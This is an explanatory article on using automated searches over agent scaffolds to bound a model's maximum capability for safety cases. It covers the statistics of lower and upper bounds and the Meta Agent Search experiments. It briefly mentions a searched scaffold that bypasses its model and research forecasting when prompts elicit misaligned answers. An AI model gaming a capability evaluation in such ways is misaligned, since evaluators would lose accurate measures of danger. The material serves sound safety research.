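# Automated search over agent designs as a way to estimate the most a model can be made to do

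## Agent scaffolds and the question of a model's maximum capability

A large language model on its own turns one piece of text into another. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps no information from one request to the next. A scaffold is the software people build around the model to supply what it lacks. It includes the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn trained weights into an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps. Many papers from 2026 use the word "harness" instead. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, calls the two words near-synonyms.

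Since 2024, researchers have handed part of this design work to AI systems. In a scaffold search, an automated loop writes a scaffold, tests it on a set of tasks and uses the result to write another. The model's scores can rise considerably even though its weights stay fixed. This matters to anyone judging whether a model is dangerous. If a search could find the best possible scaffold, the model's score with that scaffold would show the most it can be made to do.

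### One task, with and without a scaffold

Suppose customers of an online shop in some countries see the wrong total at checkout. A bare model receives the bug report as its prompt and returns a patch. It has never seen the shop's code, so it has to guess the names of files and functions, and the attempt ends after that one reply. Even a strong programmer would probably fail under these conditions, and we would learn little about the programmer's ability from the failure.

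The same model can also be run inside a small agent. The smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues studied, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python, with a loop, a single tool (the command line), a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. A scaffold of this kind sends the model the bug report and an instruction to reply with a command. The model replies with a search for the code that computes the total. The scaffold runs the search, adds the output to the message list, which serves as the agent's memory, and sends the whole list back. Once the model has seen the right file, it edits the tax calculation and runs the shop's tests. Two of them fail, and the scaffold adds the error messages to the list. The model revises its edit, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the agent reaches its cost or step limit.

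The model had the same weights in both cases, but in the second it could read the code, keep a record of what it had found, and get feedback showing that its first fix was wrong.

Designers can add much more than this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt construction, answer processing, tool calls and state tracking among the jobs of the code around the model. Some coding agents start sub-agents or carry memories from one session to the next, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools. Designers may also write all or part of a scaffold as a workflow, which is a fixed sequence or graph of model calls. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that retrieves files, proposes edits, runs tests and then has a verifier decide whether to revise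 or stop.

Larger scaffolds do not reliably produce higher scores. Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent's reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different models and dates, but it suggests that a scaffold's length is not a reliable guide to its quality.

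A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with one scaffold, its tools and its compute budget. Published results often don't make this clear. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks and report that scaffolds strongly affect both accuracy and cost. They could find earlier work that had tested four or more of their models with the same scaffold for only two of those benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the capability as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

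### What a safety argument needs from a test

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, for example by giving it a command line before testing its programming or rewriting a prompt that confuses it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists scaffolds among the main techniques, along with prompting, tools and picking the best of several answers. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Evaluators who skip elicitation may badly underestimate what a skilled user could get from the model.

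That risk matters for one common argument in safety cases, which are structured rationales that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments into four kinds. The simplest is the inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even when others try to make it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rest mainly on inability, and that this reliance will end as models cross dangerous thresholds. A companion proposal, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), develops the inability argument for cyberattacks.

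An inability argument covers far more than the tested configuration. Clymer and colleagues want it to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of compute. The model's users may build scaffolds that did not exist when it was tested.

A little notation helps here. Fix a model, a class of scaffolds *S* and a budget *B* per task. Write *p*(*s*) for the true success rate of the model inside scaffold *s*. The achievable maximum is

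*p*\* = the largest *p*(*s*) over all scaffolds *s* in *S* that stay within *B*.

Testing one scaffold *s*₀ yields an estimate of *p*(*s*₀), and *p*(*s*₀) ≤ *p*\* by definition, so the test gives a lower bound on the model's maximum. If an agent breaks into 30% of a set of practice servers, the model's maximum on such servers is at least 30%, give or take sampling error. An inability argument needs an upper bound, such as a guarantee that no scaffold costing under $100 per server would get past 40%. A single working scaffold is enough to establish a capability, but an untested scaffold might still succeed after a thousand others have failed.

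OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for testing its models for severe risks, calls for using the "best presently-available scaffolds" and treats the result of any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps that position and adds safety margins. A blog commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that evaluations do give a lower bound "but the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". Both positions seem right, since a test gives a lower bound but a decision to release a model requires an upper one.

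Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team, the group that attacks a system to test it, "will likely not discover optimal scaffolding" for a task. They say the team must instead show that it is sufficiently competitive with the people who might misuse the model, or that later advances in scaffolding will be small or easy to monitor. This replaces a claim about every possible scaffold with a comparison between two groups of designers, which is a weaker claim but easier to test. A strong automated search might make the weaker claim easier to defend.

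### More attempts with the same scaffold

Test-time scaling can improve an agent's results without changing its scaffold, by using more compute while solving a task. For example, the agent could attempt the checkout bug ten times instead of once. The definition of the achievable maximum therefore has to include a budget.

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. An agent that fixes the bug in one attempt out of four has a pass@1 of 0.25. To estimate pass@k, evaluators run *n* attempts, count the *c* that succeed, and compute

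pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends this formula over the tempting shortcut of 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, which on average comes out too low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an example with 50 successes in 200 attempts. It puts pass@10 at about 0.94, which is what the shortcut gives; the full formula gives 0.948.

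Pass@k assumes that something can recognise the successful attempt. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks agents to arrange scattered information into hierarchies, shows how much the gain from repeated runs depends on this. Combining three runs of one agent by consensus or majority vote changed its mean score by −0.2 and +0.5 points respectively, and used three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Picking each task's best run using the reference answer added 4.5 points. For a dangerous capability, the gain from picking the best run may often be the relevant one, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

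Extra attempts also raise performance at a known rate. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures performance in Elo, the rating scale from chess, and proves that keeping the best of many independent attempts raises the rating in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. Coding agents that work in one long session do no better than this once the scaffold has condensed their history a few times to fit the model's input. Any scaffold search has to beat that baseline, because a scaffold that makes ten model calls where another makes one has had ten chances to be right and may score higher without being better designed.

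### The search loop

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, break a scaffold search into a search space (the scaffolds it can express), a search algorithm (how it moves among them) and an evaluation function (how it scores each one). Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ADIAS*, write the procedure down in a form general enough to cover most methods. The model, the tasks and the scoring code stay fixed, and the loop runs as follows:

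1. Start from a seed design, which may be as simple as a single model call, and score it.
2. Show the record of past scaffolds and their results to a meta-agent, the AI system that proposes new scaffolds, and have it write the next one.
3. Run the new scaffold on the search set, the tasks reserved for scoring candidates during the search.
4. Store the scaffold with its score, and often with a transcript of what the agent did.
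5. Return to step 2 until the budget of rounds runs out.
6. Take the scaffold with the best score and measure it on the held-out set, tasks that the search never saw.

Jiang and colleagues divide the search set further. The meta-agent learns from failures on one part, and the winning scaffold is the one with the best score on the other. Their searches are short, with ten rounds and fifteen training episodes per round.

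Step 6 guards against luck. Suppose a search tries 25 equally good scaffolds, each with a 50% chance of solving any given task, and scores each on 20 tasks. The chance that at least one scores 70% or more is about three in four. The search would then report a best-found score of at least 70%, although the scaffold's true success rate is 50%. Real searches can also fit their search tasks too closely. *HarnessCompass* (2026) cites an evaluation in which such methods often did this and performed poorly on other tasks. The score to use as a lower bound, within sampling error, is therefore the one measured on held-out tasks, since the score from the search set may be too high.

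### From hand-tuned prompts to whole programs

People wrote the first scaffolds by hand. In 2022 researchers found that models reason better when the prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Others added external memory, tools and reflection, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. Finding the right wording took a lot of work, and *SePO* (2026) gives this as the reason the first automated prompt optimisers were developed. One of these, OPRO, has a model write new instructions based on how earlier ones scored. Another, PromptBreeder, mutates prompts as an evolutionary algorithm does.

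These methods change only the wording of prompts. If the fixed workflow has no testing step, they will not add one. A second group of systems therefore began to adjust the agent's structure. DyLAN and GPTSwarm treat an agent as a network of model calls and optimise the connections between them, and DSPy searches over combinations of predefined modules. Designers still fixed the tools and much else in advance.

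In 2024, Hu and colleagues took the remaining step with Meta Agent Search, an algorithm in which a meta-agent writes the whole agent as a Python program. AFlow soon applied tree search to workflows written as code. Because a general programming language can express any computable procedure, the search space now contains, in theory, every possible scaffold. Hu and colleagues compare automated agent design to neural architecture search, which had already replaced much of the hand design of neural networks.

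However, a search may not find the best scaffold even if its search space contains it. Hu and colleagues themselves warn that a search may get stuck in a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, though a quite different design is better. For example, if an agent drafts one patch and checks it twice, any tweak to its prompts might make it worse, while an agent that first wrote a test to reproduce the bug would do much better. A meta-agent that mostly varies designs already in its archive might never find the second design.

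When an automated search over agent designs stops improving, it may have come close to the most the model can do within the budget, or the meta-agent may only have run out of proposals that work. The record of scores can look the same in both cases. Suppose the held-out score on a set of hacking tasks climbs from 30% to 45% over ten rounds and then stays there for twenty more. If 45% is close to the maximum, a danger threshold of 60% is well out of reach. But if the meta-agent spent those twenty rounds on variants of one idea, someone with a different idea might reach 65% a month later.

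## What theory says a search can prove about the best design

A scaffold search tests only a few dozen of a vast number of possible designs. An evaluator can use probability theory to work out fairly exactly what those scores imply about the untested designs, but the answer depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes about them.

### Defining the achievable maximum

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the aim of such a search as finding the scaffold with the highest average reward over tasks and runs, for a fixed model and distribution of tasks. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, that average is the success rate *p*(*s*), and the achievable maximum *p*\* is its largest value within the class *S* and the budget *B*. The task distribution, *D*, is new here, and changing it from web servers to industrial controllers may change both the best scaffold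 and its score. The definition also covers an attacker who owns several specialised scaffolds, because a program that tries each of them in turn is itself a scaffold, though it costs more to run.

If *S* contains every possible program, *p*\* no longer measures the model. Suppose the tasks are 200 published hacking exercises. One program in *S* holds a table of all 200 solutions and prints the right one without calling the model. Its success rate is 100%, so *p*\* is 100% for every model, including one that produces random text. (A real search has produced a scaffold that never calls its model.) The table fails on new tasks, but the scaffold can still contain other software that solves them. If the tasks are chess positions, it can contain a chess engine, and *p*\* then measures the engine.

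Two limits fix the definition. The first restricts outside knowledge. Evaluators can settle *S* before they draw the test tasks, draw them from a pool too large for any lookup table to cover, list the permitted tools and databases, and forbid calls to other capable models. Capping the scaffold's length would not be enough, since 200 solutions of 1,000 characters each take only 200 kilobytes, less than the source code of a large coding agent. The second restricts compute, and the budget has to count ordinary processor time as well as model tokens. Otherwise a scaffold could crack a password by brute force and evaluators would credit the model.

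How strictly to limit the class of agent designs depends on the question. Real attackers can use public databases of software flaws, so excluding designs that use them would understate the danger. An evaluator who wants to know what the model itself contributes can run the same scaffolds with a much weaker model and compare the scores.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

One good scaffold is enough to give a lower bound on *p*\*, subject to sampling error. If an agent solves 30 of 100 held-out tasks, its true success rate is at least about 22% with 95% confidence, and *p*\* is at least as high as that rate. This holds whether the evaluators found the scaffold through a careful search, by luck or by copying it from a rival, as long as the 100 tasks played no part in the choice. Lee and colleagues meet this condition by hiding the test results from the meta-agent.

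An upper bound has to cover scaffolds that nobody ran. In a small enough class, evaluators could run them all. A toy class with five slots (such as planner, memory and checker) and ten options for each has 100,000 designs. To be 95% confident that no design's true success rate exceeds its measured score by more than five points, evaluators would need about 2,900 tasks per design by a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), or nearly 300 million runs in total. They could avoid many of these runs by dropping weak designs early. But they could not run every design that can be written as free-form code. The 100 lines of mini-SWE-agent come to perhaps 1,000 tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 texts of that length.

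No success rate can exceed 100%, so a search that reaches a true rate of 97% is within three percentage points of the maximum. This limit is useless for an inability argument, which needs an upper bound when scores are low.

The remaining option is to assume something about the tasks or about how scores vary across the class of designs. In the best case, a known fact about the tasks can give a proof. Suppose the task is to guess a random 128-bit key, the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", and the budget allows a million guesses. Then no scaffold can succeed with a probability above 10^6/2^128, or about 3 in 10^33. Real hacking tasks seldom allow such a proof, because a flaw in the surrounding software may offer a way around the key. Evaluators then have to rely on weaker assumptions, such as that scores vary smoothly between similar designs, or that one meta-agent's proposals are a fair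 sample of what any designer would try.

### Sixty draws from one meta-agent

The assumption about fair samples is easiest to examine when the proposals are independent. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) treats each new scaffold as a random draw from the meta-agent's distribution, given whatever earlier designs the meta-agent is shown. In the paper's "parallel" condition, the meta-agent is shown only the same seven starting designs each time, so the draws are independent. Sixty draws is realistic for a search, because a typical run of Meta-Harness evaluates about 60 scaffolds.

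If we rank every design the meta-agent might propose by true success rate, counting each as often as the meta-agent would propose it, a single draw misses the top 5% with probability 0.95. All sixty draws miss it with probability 0.95^60, or about 0.046, so the search includes a top-5% design about 95% of the time. This holds for a design space of any size or shape, which is why random search works better than people tend to expect.

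However, the guarantee covers only the designs this meta-agent tends to propose. If nearly all its proposals draft a patch and then check it, the top 5% may be only slightly better versions of that approach. Suppose a much better design, which first writes a test to reproduce the bug, comes up once in 10,000 draws. The chance that sixty draws include it is 1 − 0.9999^60, or about 0.6%.

| How often the meta-agent proposes the design | Chance that 60 draws include it | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
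|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | about 30,000 |

A different meta-agent, or a person who has just read the relevant paper, might propose on the first day a design that one meta-agent rarely finds. A design's rarity depends on the designer, and an evaluator cannot infer it from the scores.

Most real searches show the meta-agent its earlier results, so the draws are not independent. That can help if the results point towards the rare design. But if the chance of proposing it stays below 1 in 10,000 in every round, whatever has happened before, sixty rounds will find it at most 0.6% of the time. El and colleagues also have evidence that the history may not help much. Across four benchmarks, agents averaged 52.2% on held-out questions when the meta-agent saw the full history, 55.2% when it saw only the best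 earlier designs, and 55.9% in the parallel condition. These are means of three runs with one generation of meta-agent, and a stronger one may learn more from its failures.

### The optimizer's curse

The calculation so far assumes that evaluators know each scaffold's true success rate. In practice they have only noisy scores, and the effect of luck, which held-out tasks guard against, can be large.

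Suppose sixty scaffolds all have a true success rate of 50%, and evaluators test each on 50 tasks with independent outcomes. The standard deviation of a single score is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 points. The highest of sixty such scores is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 66% despite being no better than the others. With 500 tasks per scaffold, the winner would still score about 55%.

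Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and economists know a close relative as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is probably someone who overestimated the prize. van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the highest of several unbiased estimates is on average too high, unless the truly best options are certain to come out on top. For *M* options, the average excess is at most

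√( (*M* − 1)/*M* × the sum of the variances of the *M* estimates ).

In the example with sixty scaffolds, this comes to 54 points, more than the distance from 50% to 100%. An evaluator therefore can't subtract the worst case and get a useful estimate.

Testing the winner on fresh tasks gives an unbiased estimate of that scaffold's success rate. This estimate tends to be lower than the best rate among all sixty, because noise sometimes causes a worse scaffold to be selected. Van Hasselt recounts an experiment on a classifier whose true error rate was 50%. The best result over many settings gave an estimated error of 41.7%, while a form of cross-validation that keeps selection and testing separate gave 54.2%. No method is unbiased in every case, but for a lower bound it is better to underestimate the success rate than to overestimate it.

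The best-found score on the search set can therefore overstate the chosen scaffold's true rate while understating *p*\*. In the example, the score of 66% is 16 points above the chosen scaffold's true rate. If an untested scaffold in the class would reach 80%, the score is also 14 points below *p*\*. The inflated score is not necessarily a cautious estimate of the maximum, because the two errors are unrelated. Inflation depends on how many scaffolds and tasks the search used, and the shortfall depends on scaffolds outside the search. If every scaffold in the class had a true rate of 50%, the best-found score would be 16 points above the achievable maximum.

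Real searches probably inflate scores less than the example does, because they test all scaffolds on the same tasks and chance affects the scores of similar scaffolds in similar ways. The agents that El and colleagues selected in the parallel condition averaged 60.0% on the search set and 55.9% on held-out questions. Scores fell by 8.5 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and did not fall on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Some of these differences may arise because one sample had easier questions than the other.

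### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready introduced for search in the 1990s, show that every search algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to a fixed set of designs. On that average, no algorithm beats random guessing, and one that moves toward higher scores does no better than one that moves toward lower scores.

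This result need not limit scaffold search in practice, because the average is dominated by unrealistic cases. In nearly all of them the scores are pure noise, so adding a comment to a scaffold's code would change its score as much as replacing the scaffold. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, discuss a sharper version, in which search methods perform equally if and only if the possible scoring functions are all equally likely and any reshuffling of the scores among the designs yields another function in the set. They conclude that practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, reviews an argument that the condition fails for searches over problem-solving procedures, which include scaffold searches. McDermott also reports that nobody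 seems to have used the theorems to demonstrate a limit on performance in practice.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert argues that a search does well to the extent that it fits the problems it is applied to, and that showing that real problems have structure does not show that a given algorithm exploits it. McDermott replies that general-purpose algorithms already fit the problems people care about, because researchers kept the ones that worked. Meta-agents probably fit these problems too, since their training data contain a lot of software that people wrote to solve real problems. But the fit could be good for web programming and poor for an obscure kind of attack, and finding out requires experiments.

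The theorems also don't count against scaffold search in particular, because they apply equally to widely accepted methods. Wolpert shows that, without some assumption about the world, there is no formal reason to prefer the method with the best score on held-out data over the one with the worst, yet researchers still use held-out data. The relevant limit is simpler and needs no theorem. If the scores of tested scaffolds are unrelated to those of untested ones, testing sixty scaffolds sets no upper bound on the score of the next.

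### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) takes any polynomial equation and constructs two programs that both search for a whole-number solution. If they find one, the first then behaves like a program that has the property and the second like a program that lacks it. If no solution exists, both search forever and behave identically. A tool that could decide the property would therefore give the two programs different answers exactly when the equation has a solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine whether a solution exists for all equations.

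Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply this kind of reasoning to a fixed language model that a scaffold connects to a computer. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent does harm requires predicting whether the harmless program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do for all programs. So no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run something equivalent to a given dangerous program.

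A fixed budget and a cap on scaffold length make the achievable maximum knowable in principle. Every run stops when it has used up its budget *B*, so evaluators can estimate any scaffold's success rate as precisely as they like by running it often enough. The length cap makes the class of scaffolds finite, so in principle they could test all of it, but checking something like 10^5000 programs would take an impractical amount of computation. Franco and Gershenson find the same effect when the problem is deciding whether an agent is safe. An algorithm can decide this once the context, the values and the running time have finite limits, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, so every known method takes an impractical amount of time on the hardest cases.

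*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that Rice's theorem, which is about programs in general, does not rule out analysing particular ones. For example, an engineer can prove that a scaffold with no network connection sends no email, whatever the model inside it writes. However, Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe as a group, so an upper bound for single agents would not cover a scaffold that links several.

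### Extrapolating from the scores

If evaluators can't test the remaining scaffolds, they might still predict what a longer search would find. Researchers who tune neural networks face a similar problem, because they try many settings (hyperparameters) and keep the best. Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose that they report the expected best score for every search length up to the one they used. Given *N* scores from random search, let *F*(*v*) be the share of scores at or below *v*, and *G*(*v*) the share strictly below it. The expected best of *n* trials is then approximately

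the sum over all observed scores *v* of *v* × ( *F*(*v*)^*n* − *G*(*v*)^*n* ).

The curve can show that the ranking of two models changes with the search budget. In a text-classification task with 50 trials per model, a simple logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets below about ten trials, and a neural network had the higher expected score for larger budgets.

A flat expected-maximum curve from sixty scaffolds is no evidence of a ceiling, though. As *n* grows, the estimate approaches the highest score in the sample and can't pass it, so the curve flattens even if far better designs exist. Dodge, Card and colleagues warn about this and make no claim beyond the number of trials they ran.

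The curve is also biased within its own range. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimate is on average too low and offers a corrected version, which counts groups of distinct trials in the same way as the standard formula for pass@k. The paper also tests the usual method of computing error bars for the curve, which resamples the observed scores. In simulations with 50 trials, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by *n* = 20. Resampling cannot produce a score higher than the best one observed, and the estimate depends mainly on the highest scores.

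Estimating how far scores could rise above those sampled requires assuming a shape for the upper tail of their distribution. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) derives one for random search over hyperparameters. Close to a smooth peak, performance falls off roughly as a quadratic function of the distance from it. If *b* is the height of the peak, the share of random settings that score above *y* is then proportional to (*b* − *y*)^(*γ*/2), where *γ* is the effective number of hyperparameters. Fitting this curve, with an extra term for random noise, gives an estimate of *b* with a confidence interval, and so provides the kind of upper bound an inability argument requires.

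The formula works well for the kind of search it was designed for. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 models in each of three settings, and the formula closely matched the best 34% to 57% of the scores. With 48 trials, error bands that assumed nothing about shape became useless after 8, while the formula's bands extended beyond 48. But the method requires that the search space contain the optimum and that performance vary smoothly around it. Performance plausibly varies smoothly with learning rate, but often not with program code, where changing one line can break a scaffold and adding one tool can make a whole group of tasks solvable. The fit can also miss rare designs. If 9,999 proposals in 10,000 belong to a family that peaks at 50% and the remaining one would reach 70%, sixty draws will probably all come from that family, and the fit could put a narrow interval around 50%.

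Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs, gives a more general description of the tail. Jones, Tong and colleagues use it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to predict failures that a small test would miss. For each query, they measure the probability *p* that the model responds with some harmful behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises, once scores are high enough. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

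From 900 queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological information, the researchers forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. This is impressive for very rare events but too coarse to distinguish a success rate of 45% from one of 60%. In an experiment closer to the scaffold problem, they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They then forecast the highest probability that any prompt would lead the model to pick a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. When no tested prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, the forecasts missed by 14 percentage points on average.

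Their method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme-value theory to forecast the worst of many unseen queries, and it makes the same assumption. For scaffolds, the equivalent assumption is that all future designs come from the same meta-agent working in the same way.

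Even if that were true, the answer could depend on the formula chosen for the tail. Suppose one proposal in six has a true success rate of at least 45%, and one in sixty has at least 50%. Extending the straight line of Jones and colleagues through these two points predicts about 64% for the best one in 60,000. Their formula has no ceiling below 100%, so the forecast keeps climbing towards it as the number of draws grows. The quadratic formula, with *γ* set to 4 for illustration, passes through the same two points but levels off at about 52%. If the danger threshold were 60%, the model would be above it on the first forecast and below it on the second. Sixty noisy scores would rarely be enough to tell which curve is right, and neither forecast covers designs that a different meta-agent might propose later.

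## Experiments in which a model designs agents and workflows

The designs a search can find depend on what its meta-agent tends to propose. Two experiments from 2024, Meta Agent Search and AFlow, produced early, detailed records of these proposals, and later searches often use them as baselines. The two experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and DeepSeek-V2.5, all of which are now old. The scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the experiments still show how a search reaches its best score.

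### How Meta Agent Search works

In Meta Agent Search, an agent is a single Python function that receives a task and returns an answer. Hu and colleagues supply a framework of under 100 lines with the parts that every design needs. The main one is a module that sends a prompt to a model under a chosen role and temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's replies are. The search then runs as follows:

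1. Fill an archive with hand-built seed designs and their scores. One seed samples several chains of thought and combines the answers, another has the model criticise and revise its own work, and a third stages a debate between copies of the model.
2. Show the meta-agent the framework, the whole archive and a list of common coding mistakes. The prompt asks it to maximise the score by "proposing interestingly new agents" and to borrow ideas from research papers, including papers from other fields. The meta-agent returns its reasoning, a name for the design and the code.
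3. Have the meta-agent review its design twice. The first review asks whether the design really differs from those in the archive, whether the code does what the description promises, and what would improve it. The second checks the code against the list of common mistakes.
4. Run the agent on the search set. If the code crashes, the meta-agent sees the error and tries to fix it, up to five times.
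5. Add the agent and its score to the archive, however low the score, and return to step 2.

A weak design stays in the archive because it may contain an idea useful in a later design. Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds on logic puzzles and 30 on each of four other benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the meta-agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 in the agents it designed. A run cost $300 to $500, mostly for testing the agents.

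### The best agent for ARC puzzles

The logic puzzles came from ARC, a benchmark in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The agents wrote the rule as a program, which they could run on the example pairs.

The best design, which the meta-agent named "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent", asks GPT-3.5 for five candidate programs and keeps those that solve at least one example. For each program it keeps, it asks for comments like those a human reviewer might make, and then for comments from three "experts" on efficiency, readability and simplicity. The model uses the comments to revise each program up to three times. The agent then ranks the results by the number of examples they solve, and in one last call the model reads the top three and writes the final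 program. If the agent keeps all five candidates, this takes 41 model calls for one puzzle.

Hu and colleagues trace the design to earlier entries in the archive. The idea of drafting several answers, refining them and combining the best appeared in round 3, and three ideas about feedback appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. They see this as evidence that the meta-agent builds on its discoveries, although El and colleagues later got better results from a meta-agent that ignored its earlier discoveries.

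The code as published also contains two mistakes. A line meant to remove repetition from the feedback splits the comments into single words, discards duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the model revising the program receives a jumble of words. The code also stores all three experts' comments under the same label, so only the last set survives. Nobody seems to have reported what happens to the score when these lines are fixed. After 25 rounds of search, the final design still had obvious small repairs left to try, so it may not even be a local optimum.

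### Gains over hand-built agents

On ARC, this agent solved 13.7% of 60 held-out puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-built agent. The puzzles were easy, with grids no larger than five by five, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Hu and colleagues tested every discovered agent on these 60 puzzles and used the results to pick their top three, so the 13.7% is subject to the optimizer's curse.

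The other four benchmarks used larger held-out sets, with 166 questions for GPQA and 800 for each of the other three. The DROP figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. The rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Best hand-built agent | Meta Agent Search, seeded archive | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
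| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains on reading and mathematics are far larger than the sampling error, while those on MMLU and GPQA are about the size of the error, roughly 3 points either way. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the science questions, which this kind of scaffold couldn't supply, and that its mistakes in arithmetic and reading were often slips that a second look can catch. If so, the gap between a model's score on a plain test and the highest score it can reach depends heavily on the task, and evaluators can't measure that gap on one benchmark and apply it to another.

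Searching over whole programs also beat searching over prompt wording. The prompt optimiser OPRO scored 69.1 on DROP and 30.6 on MGSM, 10 and 23 points below the seeded search.

### Transfer to other tasks and models

A scaffold fitted only to its search tasks should do badly on other tasks. To test the agents more widely, Hu and colleagues ran the three best from MGSM on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English, the best of the three scored 69.5%, against 43.6% for the best hand-built agent. On a harder variant, the scores were 31.2% and 18.0%. On DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, they were 71.9 and 65.8. On GPQA, the best of the three scored 29.9%, slightly below the 31.6% for the best hand-built agent.

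The best agent for one model was not always the best for another. The ARC agent that scored highest with GPT-3.5 scored 38.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no better than the 39.3% of a simple hand-built agent that criticises and revises its own answers. The agent that ranked third with GPT-3.5 ranked first with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 48.3%, and also with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Hu and colleagues think that GPT-3.5 needed elaborate feedback because it was bad at judging its own work, while stronger models gained more from extra rounds of simple refinement. An evaluator who tested only the GPT-3.5 winner with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have underestimated the best score found by almost ten points.

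### The claim about "any possible agentic system"

Hu and colleagues argue that their approach "theoretically enables" the discovery of any possible agentic system because Python is Turing-complete (able to express any computable procedure). In their slides for a 2025 conference, they reduce this argument to an arrow from Turing completeness to "ANY possible agents".

This is nearly right as a statement about the language, but Turing completeness concerns only what a program can compute. A Python function can't look up a software flaw online without a network connection, or call a model that the framework doesn't offer. The claim therefore holds for any agent that someone could build from the supplied tools.

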